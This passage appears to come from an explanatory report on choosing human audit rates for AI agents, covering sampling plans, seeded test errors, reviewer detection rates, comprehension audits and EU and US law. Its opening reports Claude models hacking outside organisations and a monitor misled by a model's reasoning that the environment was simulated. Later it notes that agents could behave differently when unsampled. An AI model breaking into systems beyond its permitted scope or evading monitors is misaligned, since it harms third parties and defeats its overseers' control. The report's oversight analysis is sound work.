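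Anthropic's first search also missed a set of transcripts, which the company found in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. According to Anthropic's September report, this set contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems. The company had relied on an AI agent for a quick search because it wanted to disclose any incidents soon.

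Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. That is much stronger evidence than the July search provided, but it still depends on both stages recognising an intrusion.

A monitor can fail to recognize a serious incident even when it has the whole transcript. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public collection of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic later tested one of its monitoring systems on this transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning kept describing the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. A company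 that had relied on the monitor's results with the reasoning included would probably have recorded the run as clean.

An internal research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, but this also turned out to be weak evidence of better behaviour. In July, Anthropic had written cautiously that the result was consistent with newer models behaving better. When Anthropic later reran the model from the point where it had stopped, the model stopped again in only about 5.5% of runs.

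At the end of August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking other organisations, and promised a more detailed account. As with Anthropic's July search, the strength of this evidence depends on which transcripts METR searched and how many intrusions its method would have caught.

Companies may have a reason not to search this thoroughly. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* observes that duties to report AI incidents begin only once a company knows about them. A company that audits less will therefore have lower costs and fewer incidents to report.

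### After a model update or a new task

Audits of an old model are weak evidence about its replacement, because the two may behave quite differently.

After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted targets. It then measured the share of runs in which each of eight models took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into another organisation's system. The share ranged from 12% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 82% for Claude Mythos 5. Newer models weren't always safer, as the share rose from 22% for Opus 4.7 to 39% for Opus 4.8, then fell to 31% for Opus 5.

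These percentages don't predict behaviour in ordinary work. An automated tester was trying to provoke harmful actions, and the models that took them always described the situation, correctly, as fake in some way. Anthropic also has reservations about the exact order of the models. But the differences are large enough that a company shouldn't assume one model's record applies to the next without checking.

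Mythos 5 shows how convenience can decide which version of a model is chosen when a test isn't sensitive enough to separate them. Anthropic trained two versions, only one of them on tasks designed to teach it limits, for example by rewarding it for accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle made a task impossible. The version trained without these tasks scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the extra tasks made the model lazy. Anthropic chose the version trained without them.

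Anthropic now considers this a mistake and thinks leaving out the tasks probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually poor behaviour. The tests showed only that any difference in safety between the two versions was too small for those tests to distinguish from chance. A company makes the same mistake if it audits 50 actions before and after cutting review, sees no clear change and concludes that the cut did no harm.

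Frequent updates can keep a company from building a useful record. If the refund shop audits 2% of 1,000 refunds a week and its supplier changes the model every two months, the shop completes about 170 audits of each version. Even if its reviewers are perfect and find no errors, it can only claim an error rate below 1.7%. At a 20% audit rate, it would complete about 1,700 audits and could claim an error rate below 0.2%. Adding up audits across versions gives a more impressive total, but the earlier audits are evidence about the current version only to the extent that the versions behave alike.

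New tasks cause the same problem even if the model doesn't change. Suppose the shop also lets its agent handle refunds for damaged goods, which make up 100 of the 1,000 weekly refunds, and the agent gets 5% of these wrong, or five a week. A 2% random sample would include about two damaged-goods refunds a week, so even a perfect reviewer would take ten weeks on average to find the first error. By then the agent would have made about 50 errors, and the shop's overall record would still look excellent.

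Anthropic's pre-release tests had a similar gap. They had never included a hacking exercise that had no solution within its limits and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. The models' results on other exercises gave no warning of what they would do in this one.

### Why cuts are hard to reverse

A mistaken cut to review matters more because it is harder to reverse than to make, since the company soon spends the savings on something else. In the earlier example of an agent that takes 100,000 actions a month, moving from full review to a 5% sample saved $142,500 a month. Once next year's budget has allocated that money elsewhere, a manager who wants to restore full review has to request it as new spending. The manager also has to explain why the agent needs more checking, using a record that now gains only a twentieth as many audits each month.

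The reviewers will have moved on too. Full review needed 21 people, while one person can nearly handle the sample. If hiring and training the other 20 takes three months, and a model update has raised the error rate to 2%, the agent will make another 6,000 errors before the new reviewers start. The company could pause the agent in the meantime, but by then other departments may rely on its speed. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments after the July incidents, and some were still awaiting human review at the end of August.

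New reviewers may also be worse at the job than the people they replace. Chen warns that a team that leaves a whole process to an agent will lose the judgement it needs to evaluate the agent's work. According to Chen, Toyota keeps automation below 8% in certain key processes so that its workers retain their expertise. If a restored team catches 40% of the errors in the work it audits, where the old team caught 80%, the company needs twice as many audits to find the same number of errors.

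Some companies have reversed cuts quickly. Chen describes how Klarna, a payments company, replaced 700 customer service agents with AI and began rehiring after satisfaction scores fell. Commonwealth Bank of Australia replaced 45 call-centre roles with voice bots and was rehiring within days, after many customers contacted it about unresolved problems. In both cases, the people affected could tell that something was wrong and complained. A customer whose refund was €20 too high probably won't complain, and the organisations that Claude broke into didn't know they had a reason to.

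Unnecessary review can be just as hard to remove. Chen describes legal departments that demanded human approval for everything in 2023 and never revisited the policy. Such a checkpoint may waste thousands of hours, but whoever removes it will get the blame if something goes wrong. Still, a manager who wants to remove it can easily show its cost from the monthly payroll, whereas one who wants to restore a checkpoint has to estimate how many errors are being missed, and may need to pay for several hundred careful audits before anyone agrees to pay for the reviewers.

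## Rules that tie the audit rate to evidence

A company can avoid some of these arguments by deciding in advance what will raise or lower its audit rate. Factories have had rules like this since the 1940s.

### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

In 1943 Harold Dodge, a statistician at Bell Laboratories, published a way to inspect goods that leave a production line one after another. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, sets out its two steps:

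1. Check every item until i items in a row are free of faults.
2. Then check only a random fraction f of the items. On finding a faulty one, go back to step 1.

A company could apply the same steps to an agent's actions, with i = 100 and f = 5%. If p is the agent's error rate, a period of full checking lasts (1 − (1 − p)^i) / (p(1 − p)^i) actions on average, and a period of sampling lasts 1/(fp). Dividing the checked actions by all actions gives the long-run audit rate:

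f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i).

| Agent's error rate | Average period of full checking (actions) | Average period of sampling (actions) | Long-run audit rate | Escaped errors per 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 105 | 20,000 | 5.5% | 9 |
| 0.5% | 130 | 4,000 | 8% | 46 |
| 2% | 327 | 1,000 | 28% | 143 |
| 5% | 3,358 | 400 | 90% | 51 |

The audit rate rises with the error rate, so no manager has to argue for the increase. Errors that escape the audit peak at about 1.5% of actions, when the agent gets 2.5% of actions wrong. Above that error rate, the extra auditing catches enough errors that fewer escape.

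This limit holds only if reviewers catch every error they see and correct it before it does harm. The error rate must be constant, and one error must not make the next more likely, a condition that Derman, Johns and Lieberman call statistical control in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*. The run of actions must also be long, although Mayureesawan found in simulations that the formula for the audit rate was already a very good approximation at 2,000 items.

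AI agents will often break the condition of statistical control, because a model update can change the error rate overnight and one misread policy can cause fifty similar mistakes. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit on escaped errors without that condition, but a higher one. With i = 100 and f = 5%, the limit rises from 1.5% to 15.8%. The worst case is an agent that makes no mistakes under full checking and only mistakes under sampling. On average, 19 wrong actions then escape before a reviewer catches one, and 100 correct actions follow, so 19 of every 120 actions are escaped errors.

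Hryniewicz considers this case hardly realistic, and that is true of factory goods. An agent that could tell whether a person was checking its work might come closer to it. The company should therefore choose the sample at random and give the agent no sign of which actions are in it.

A sudden deterioration is more likely. When 5% of outputs are sampled, a perfect reviewer has a 5% chance of catching each error, so an average of 19 errors escape before the first catch. That average is the same whether the error rate jumps to 2% or 20%, though a worse agent makes those errors sooner.

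#### Softer and stricter versions

According to Hryniewicz, the plan's weakest point is that it returns to full checking after a single error, which makes the workload change often. An agent that takes 100,000 actions a month and gets 2% of them wrong would go back to full checking about 75 times a month. A team just large enough to check a 5% sample can't suddenly check twenty times as many actions, so the agent would have to slow down to the reviewers' pace. Reviewers who know that reporting one error means at least 100 more checks also have a reason to overlook small errors.

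Later plans tried to reduce this disruption. In 1951 Dodge and a colleague, Torrey, proposed returning to full checking only if a second error turned up soon after the first. That gave too little protection if quality suddenly fell, so they added a version in which inspectors also check the next four items after any error. A plan from 1955 lowers the sampling fraction in several steps as the record grows, much like a trust ladder. In another variant, inspectors who find a fault also check the rest of the batch it came from. That would suit AI agents well, because their logs make it easy to find neighbouring actions, which may have gone wrong for the same reason.

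A poor agent can pass the first step by luck. One with a 2% error rate will eventually complete 100 correct actions in a row, after 327 checks on average. In a stricter version of the rule, which Belyaev proposed in 1975, each error during full checking adds 100 to the number of checks still to be done. An agent that errs more than once per 100 actions on average adds checks faster than reviewers can complete them, so in the long run it stays under full checking.

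#### If reviewers miss errors

Dodge's formula depends on the errors reviewers find, so p, the error rate, has to be multiplied by the detection rate. If reviewers catch only 30% of errors, an agent with a 2% error rate looks like one with a 0.6% error rate, and its audit rate falls from 28% to about 9%. For an agent with a 5% error rate, the audit rate falls from 90% to 19%, and escaped errors rise from 51 to 471 per 10,000 actions. If the reviewer approves everything, the audit rate settles at 5% for every agent, whatever its error rate.

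Raising i from 100 to 333 would bring the audit rate for the 2% agent back to 28%. Reviewers would still catch only 30% of the errors in the actions they checked, so effective coverage would be about 8%. The company can make even this partial correction only if it knows its reviewers' detection rate.

### Seeded test items

A company can measure that rate by placing known errors, called seeded test items, in the review queue. The idea is older than airport security, where it is now most common. Schwaninger and Wales point to a 1964 text by Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

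Airports use a system called threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system immediately shows that the threat was fake, and the screener examines the bag again without it. A screener's hit rate is the share of these inserted images that the screener catches.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system put a fictional threat into 2.9% of bags, and the screeners knew that it was measuring their performance. To check whether the hit rate reflects real detection, Buser and colleagues compared it with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.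 Screeners with higher hit rates also did better in the covert tests.

But screeners found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the projected images, so a 90% hit rate on the images doesn't mean that a screener would find 90% of real threats. The average hit rate also rose over the four years. Screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognize the images, since the airport replaced as few as 10% of them a year. Buser and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

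Screeners can also tell that some projected images are fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had professional screeners rate a sample of 600 images. The screeners judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where anyone would notice it. Screeners might learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons.

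#### Choosing the errors

A company that tests the reviewers of an AI agent would have the same difficulties. Wrong refunds invented in a hurry may all have round amounts or made-up order numbers. Real errors that reviewers once missed make better test items, as long as the reviewers being tested haven't seen them.

The measured catch rate can depend heavily on which errors are planted. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems on scientific papers with inserted errors, and most systems caught more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones. On astrophysics papers, one system found 53% of the numerical errors but only 9% of the faulty citations. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Together, the AI systems caught 93. The seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of adding a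 mistake. These tests involved AI reviewers, but people may also have trouble noticing omissions. A company that seeds only wrong amounts won't learn whether its reviewers would notice a missing identity check.

Seeding can also improve detection. In an experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students searched 250 displays for a letter that appeared in only 10% of them. They missed fewer of these letters when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained the letter and gave feedback after each. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays. So if the seeded errors are all wrong amounts, reviewers may get better at finding wrong amounts but improve little at finding other errors.

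#### The number and the cost

Comparing individual reviewers takes many test items. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 per screener for a rough comparison, and an average of 214 for the higher reliability they recommend when a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining. A company that only wants its team's average detection rate can pool everyone's results. If the team catches 30 of 100 test items, that rate is probably between 21% and 40%.

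Suppose each test item takes 15 minutes to write and two minutes to review. At $45 an hour, 100 items cost about $1,275, which is little for an agent that takes 100,000 actions a month. But the refund shop's employee reads only 20 refunds a week. With two test items a week, the shop would need almost a year to collect 100 results. The company must also make sure no test item takes effect, for instance by changing only the displayed command, as in Anthropic's experiment.

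A company can measure the share of errors its whole system catches, including errors that never reach a reviewer, by placing test items at random among all of an agent's actions instead of in the review queue. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a paper on how AI companies hand review over to AI, proposes this test as a measure for policymakers. The paper also puts the share of AI agent activity that reaches dedicated human safety review below 0.01%. At that rate, fewer than one in 10,000 randomly placed test items would reach a person unless a monitor flagged them, so a company would need to add more test items to the human queue to learn how well its reviewers perform.

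### Further rules for setting the rate

#### Step-down conditions fixed in advance

If a company writes down its conditions for lowering the audit rate before it sees the results, it can't later adjust them to justify a cut it wants for other reasons. The conditions should state how many audits the company needs, how it will choose them, what detection rate it assumes and how many errors it will allow.

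Allowing no errors is a simple condition, but a good agent will often fail it. The table compares three conditions that each support the claim "fewer than 1% of actions are wrong" with 95% confidence, assuming reviewers miss no errors.

| Errors allowed | Audits needed | Chance that an agent with a 0.2% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 55% |
| 1 | 475 | 75% |
| 2 | 630 | 87% |

An agent that gets exactly 1% of actions wrong has about a 5% chance of passing any one of the three conditions. The company has to pick one condition beforehand, because an agent that may try all three in turn is more likely to pass by luck. If reviewers catch only half of the errors, the required number of audits doubles.

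The main objection is that a company can choose a lax standard. A manager who expects to be short of reviewers in December can write conditions in October that the agent will meet in November. Conditions fixed in advance keep the company from later presenting a cost-driven cut as an evidence-driven one, but they don't ensure that the standard is good. The conditions can also be too strict, if errors turn out to do less harm than the company feared. The company should then be free to change them, provided that it records the reason and judges the agent on new audits.

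#### An audit floor

An audit floor keeps some audits going whatever the record shows, so that the company notices if a very good agent gets worse.

Most people would express a floor as a percentage, but the number of audits matters more. Dodge suggested choosing the sampling fraction so that a jump to an unacceptable error rate would be unlikely to go unnoticed for long. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error in a given period, a company needs about

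3 / (detection rate × error rate it wants to notice)

audits in that period. If the error rate it wants to notice is 2% and reviewers catch 30% of errors, that makes 500 audits. For an agent with 100,000 actions a month, a monthly floor of 500 is an audit rate of 0.5% and costs about $750. The refund shop issues about 4,300 refunds a month, so it would have to audit almost 12% of them. The same percentage for both would be wasteful for the first company or useless for the second.

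A floor does waste time where people notice errors without an audit. If an agent sorts internal support tickets and staff immediately send back any that reach the wrong team, the number returned already measures the error rate. A floor also requires checks even when errors are rarer than Lijo's break-even rate. It would be reasonable to set the floor very low where errors get noticed anyway, and to insist on it where the people harmed are unlikely to complain.

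#### Higher rates for irreversible actions

A random sample will probably miss a single disastrous action, so several of the guidelines discussed earlier recommend human approval for irreversible actions. This can take little time. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as appeared true in Anthropic's sample, an agent that takes 100,000 actions a month would need 800 approvals, or about 27 hours of review.

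Deciding which actions belong on the list is hard, because a script can hide a destructive command and several reversible steps can add up to an irreversible result. Cautious managers may also keep adding to the list. If it grows to cover 20% of actions, reviewers will get 20,000 prompts a month, nearly all of them harmless, and are likely to stop reading them.

A company that reviews some actions more often than others must also keep the results for those actions separate. Suppose reviewers find 16 errors among the 800 irreversible actions and one error in a random sample of 500 others. Combining the results gives 17 errors in 1,300 audits, or 1.3%. But irreversible actions are only 0.8% of the total, and weighting each group's error rate by its share of all actions gives an overall rate of about 0.2%.

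#### Resets after model updates

A reset returns the agent to full checking when its model changes, so that an audit rate based on the old model's record isn't applied to the new one. Under Dodge's plan with i = 100, the reset would take 130 checks on average for an agent with a 0.5% error rate and 327 for one with a 2% error rate. At two minutes each, that is between four and eleven hours of work.

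Such a short reset mainly protects against a large deterioration, since 100 clean audits only put the error rate below about 3%. Restarting the whole record would be safer, but a small company whose supplier updates the model every two months might never get beyond the first step. The company can save some time by running the new model on old cases with known answers. Old cases don't include errors that only the new model makes, so the company should still check a sample of fresh work. It also needs a contract that requires the supplier to announce updates, or it won't know when to start.

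#### Workload caps

A cap on each reviewer's workload stops a company from keeping its audit rate up by rushing its reviewers. If the agent's output grows, the company has to hire more reviewers, slow the agent down or openly lower the audit rate.

European law has such a cap for airport screeners. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, quotes the rule that screeners should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a time and then stop for at least ten. Airports can give them other tasks at the checkpoint during those ten minutes. A company with no other work for its reviewers would need 50% more of them under a cap like this.

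The 20-minute limit may also be wrong for other work. CASRA reports interest in longer periods even in aviation, because rotation is harder to organise when screeners work away from the checkpoint. A company could set its own limit by comparing how many test items its reviewers catch early and late in a session.

Yu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, other measures against habituation in code review. Teams could rotate reviewers, show them how their approval rates change alongside later defects, and take a second look when someone approves many pull requests in a row. Careful reviewers can also produce long runs of approvals. If 97% of requests deserve approval, a perfect reviewer has a 22% chance of approving all of any given 50 consecutive requests.

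#### Cheaper review

A company under pressure to save money can also try to shorten each review. If it cuts the average review from 120 seconds to 90, the same staff can check a third more actions.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of how to display the work of an agent that operates a computer. With the existing display, a long list of steps and summaries, people missed small errors with large consequences. The researchers then designed an interface that spelled out what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it and were more confident in their answers, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. The time saved is a benefit, especially if the company uses it for more audits, but the company might wrongly take the added confidence as a sign that reviewers now catch more errors.

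Short checks can work if the reviewer knows where to look. In Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer that looked up only one of nine figures caught a third of the seeded errors, about twice as many as a random choice would have. Software that points people to the most doubtful part of an agent's work might help them similarly, but they would be more likely to miss errors that the software doesn't flag.

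### Who controls the rate

Someone at the company can change any of these rules, so it matters who that is and what they gain from cutting the audit rate. If a product team pays its reviewers from its own budget, each hour of review leaves less money for new features.

A separate review budget removes this temptation, but it should grow with the agent's output, or it will fall behind within months. In the running example, auditing 5% of actions at two minutes each takes about 17 hours per 10,000 actions. The company could automatically charge the product team for those hours and let a different department, such as risk management, decide how to use them. The product team would still have a reason to avoid useless output, but it couldn't save money by skipping the checks.

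The other department may have the opposite bias. It gets the blame for escaped errors and doesn't suffer from delays, so it may keep checkpoints that no longer catch errors. Reviewers outside the product team also know less about the work and need longer to understand each case. The step-down conditions should therefore bind both departments. If the agent meets them, the audit rate goes down even if risk management would prefer to keep it where it is.

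Published audit rates would let customers and rivals see a cut. As in the two-firm game, a firm has less to gain from cutting if others find out quickly. But if the audit rate is the only measure, firms have an incentive to rubber-stamp, which keeps the rate high at almost no cost. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes two measures that are harder to satisfy by rubber-stamping. One is the share of seeded flaws that both monitors and people miss. The other is the time from an agent's action to a human remedy, broken down into the time it takes for a monitor to flag the action, for a person to review it and for the problem to be fixed.

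A company that picks its own test flaws can still pick easy ones, which is a good reason to let outside auditors choose them. But auditors have conflicts of interest too, because they may depend on the audited company for income or continued access to its models, as Bodkin and colleagues point out. The strongest safeguard they describe is a mandatory audit by someone the company did not select.

### Comprehension audits

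Auditors can also test whether people understand the work they approved. Bodkin and colleagues propose this for companies that develop the most advanced AI models, where AI now writes most of the code. The audits would cover research and development, including experiments and changes to model training. One audited piece of work may consist of hundreds of pull requests or agent runs, and the people who directed it and accepted its results are accountable for all of it.

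The auditors are outside experts who work inside the company for months. They choose some work at random and some because it shows signs that nobody looked at it closely. They study it without telling the people responsible, then call a meeting of about 90 minutes at short notice, so the staff have little time to cram. The staff explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions. At least one of them must give an adequate answer on each important aspect. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since experts in general can't.

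A single critical gap is enough to fail. The contributors then stop developing that work, and the company must not release or internally use any system that depends on it until they show they understand it. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses permission to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. Staff can appeal, and the company must not punish individuals for a poor result.

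This means a company has something to lose if it lets AI write more than its staff can follow, whereas productivity targets only reward the extra output. Bodkin and colleagues also expect people to read more carefully if they might have to explain the work later. They cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

A modest number of audits can reveal a widespread problem. If staff would fail on 25% of all work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on 10%, 22 audits have a 90% chance.

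Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the time needed to introduce the auditors to the company and give them access. That is about 45 auditor hours and 7 staff hours per audit. At a guessed rate of $200 an hour, each audit would cost about $9,000 in auditors' fees. A leading AI company could easily afford this, but the refund shop could not, and Bodkin and colleagues say the method may be hard to extend beyond leading AI companies.

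No company has tried comprehension audits yet, and Bodkin and colleagues call the grading rules immature. They propose a trial, with no binding consequences, to test whether two auditors agree at least 90% of the time. If the auditors found no gaps, however, nobody could tell whether the staff understood everything or the questions were too easy. One remedy might be to borrow from seeded testing and secretly include a few people who had never seen the work they were explaining, since the audit would be too easy if they passed.

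People can understand how code works and still overlook a fault in it, so comprehension audits can't replace a measured detection rate. They also don't show what the audit rate should be, though if a company's staff fail them, that is good evidence that its audit rate is too low or its reviews aren't careful enough.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their abilities and limits, and can override or stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The research on attention suggests that awareness alone may not change much. Bodkin and colleagues note that the article doesn't clearly specify how much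 overseers have to understand.

These duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. Most refund and coding agents probably won't count as high-risk anyway.

Article 14 sets no general audit rate. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, it requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. That amounts to a 100% audit rate for one kind of decision, but the article sets no minimum detection rate.

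In 2026, Illinois passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Senate Bill 315), which requires annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. This requirement does not set the share of an agent's actions that people review, but an auditor could still make a difference by asking for that share and the evidence behind it.

Rules for banks leave a similar gap. US regulators expect banks to document and check the models they use, but their revised 2026 guidance excludes generative and agentic AI on the grounds that it is new and changing quickly.

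EU law is far more specific about airport screeners. It limits how long they may look at images and requires extra training for those who catch too few of the test threats projected into the images. A regulator could set a similar minimum detection rate for people who review AI agents, but it would first have to decide which test errors they should be able to find.
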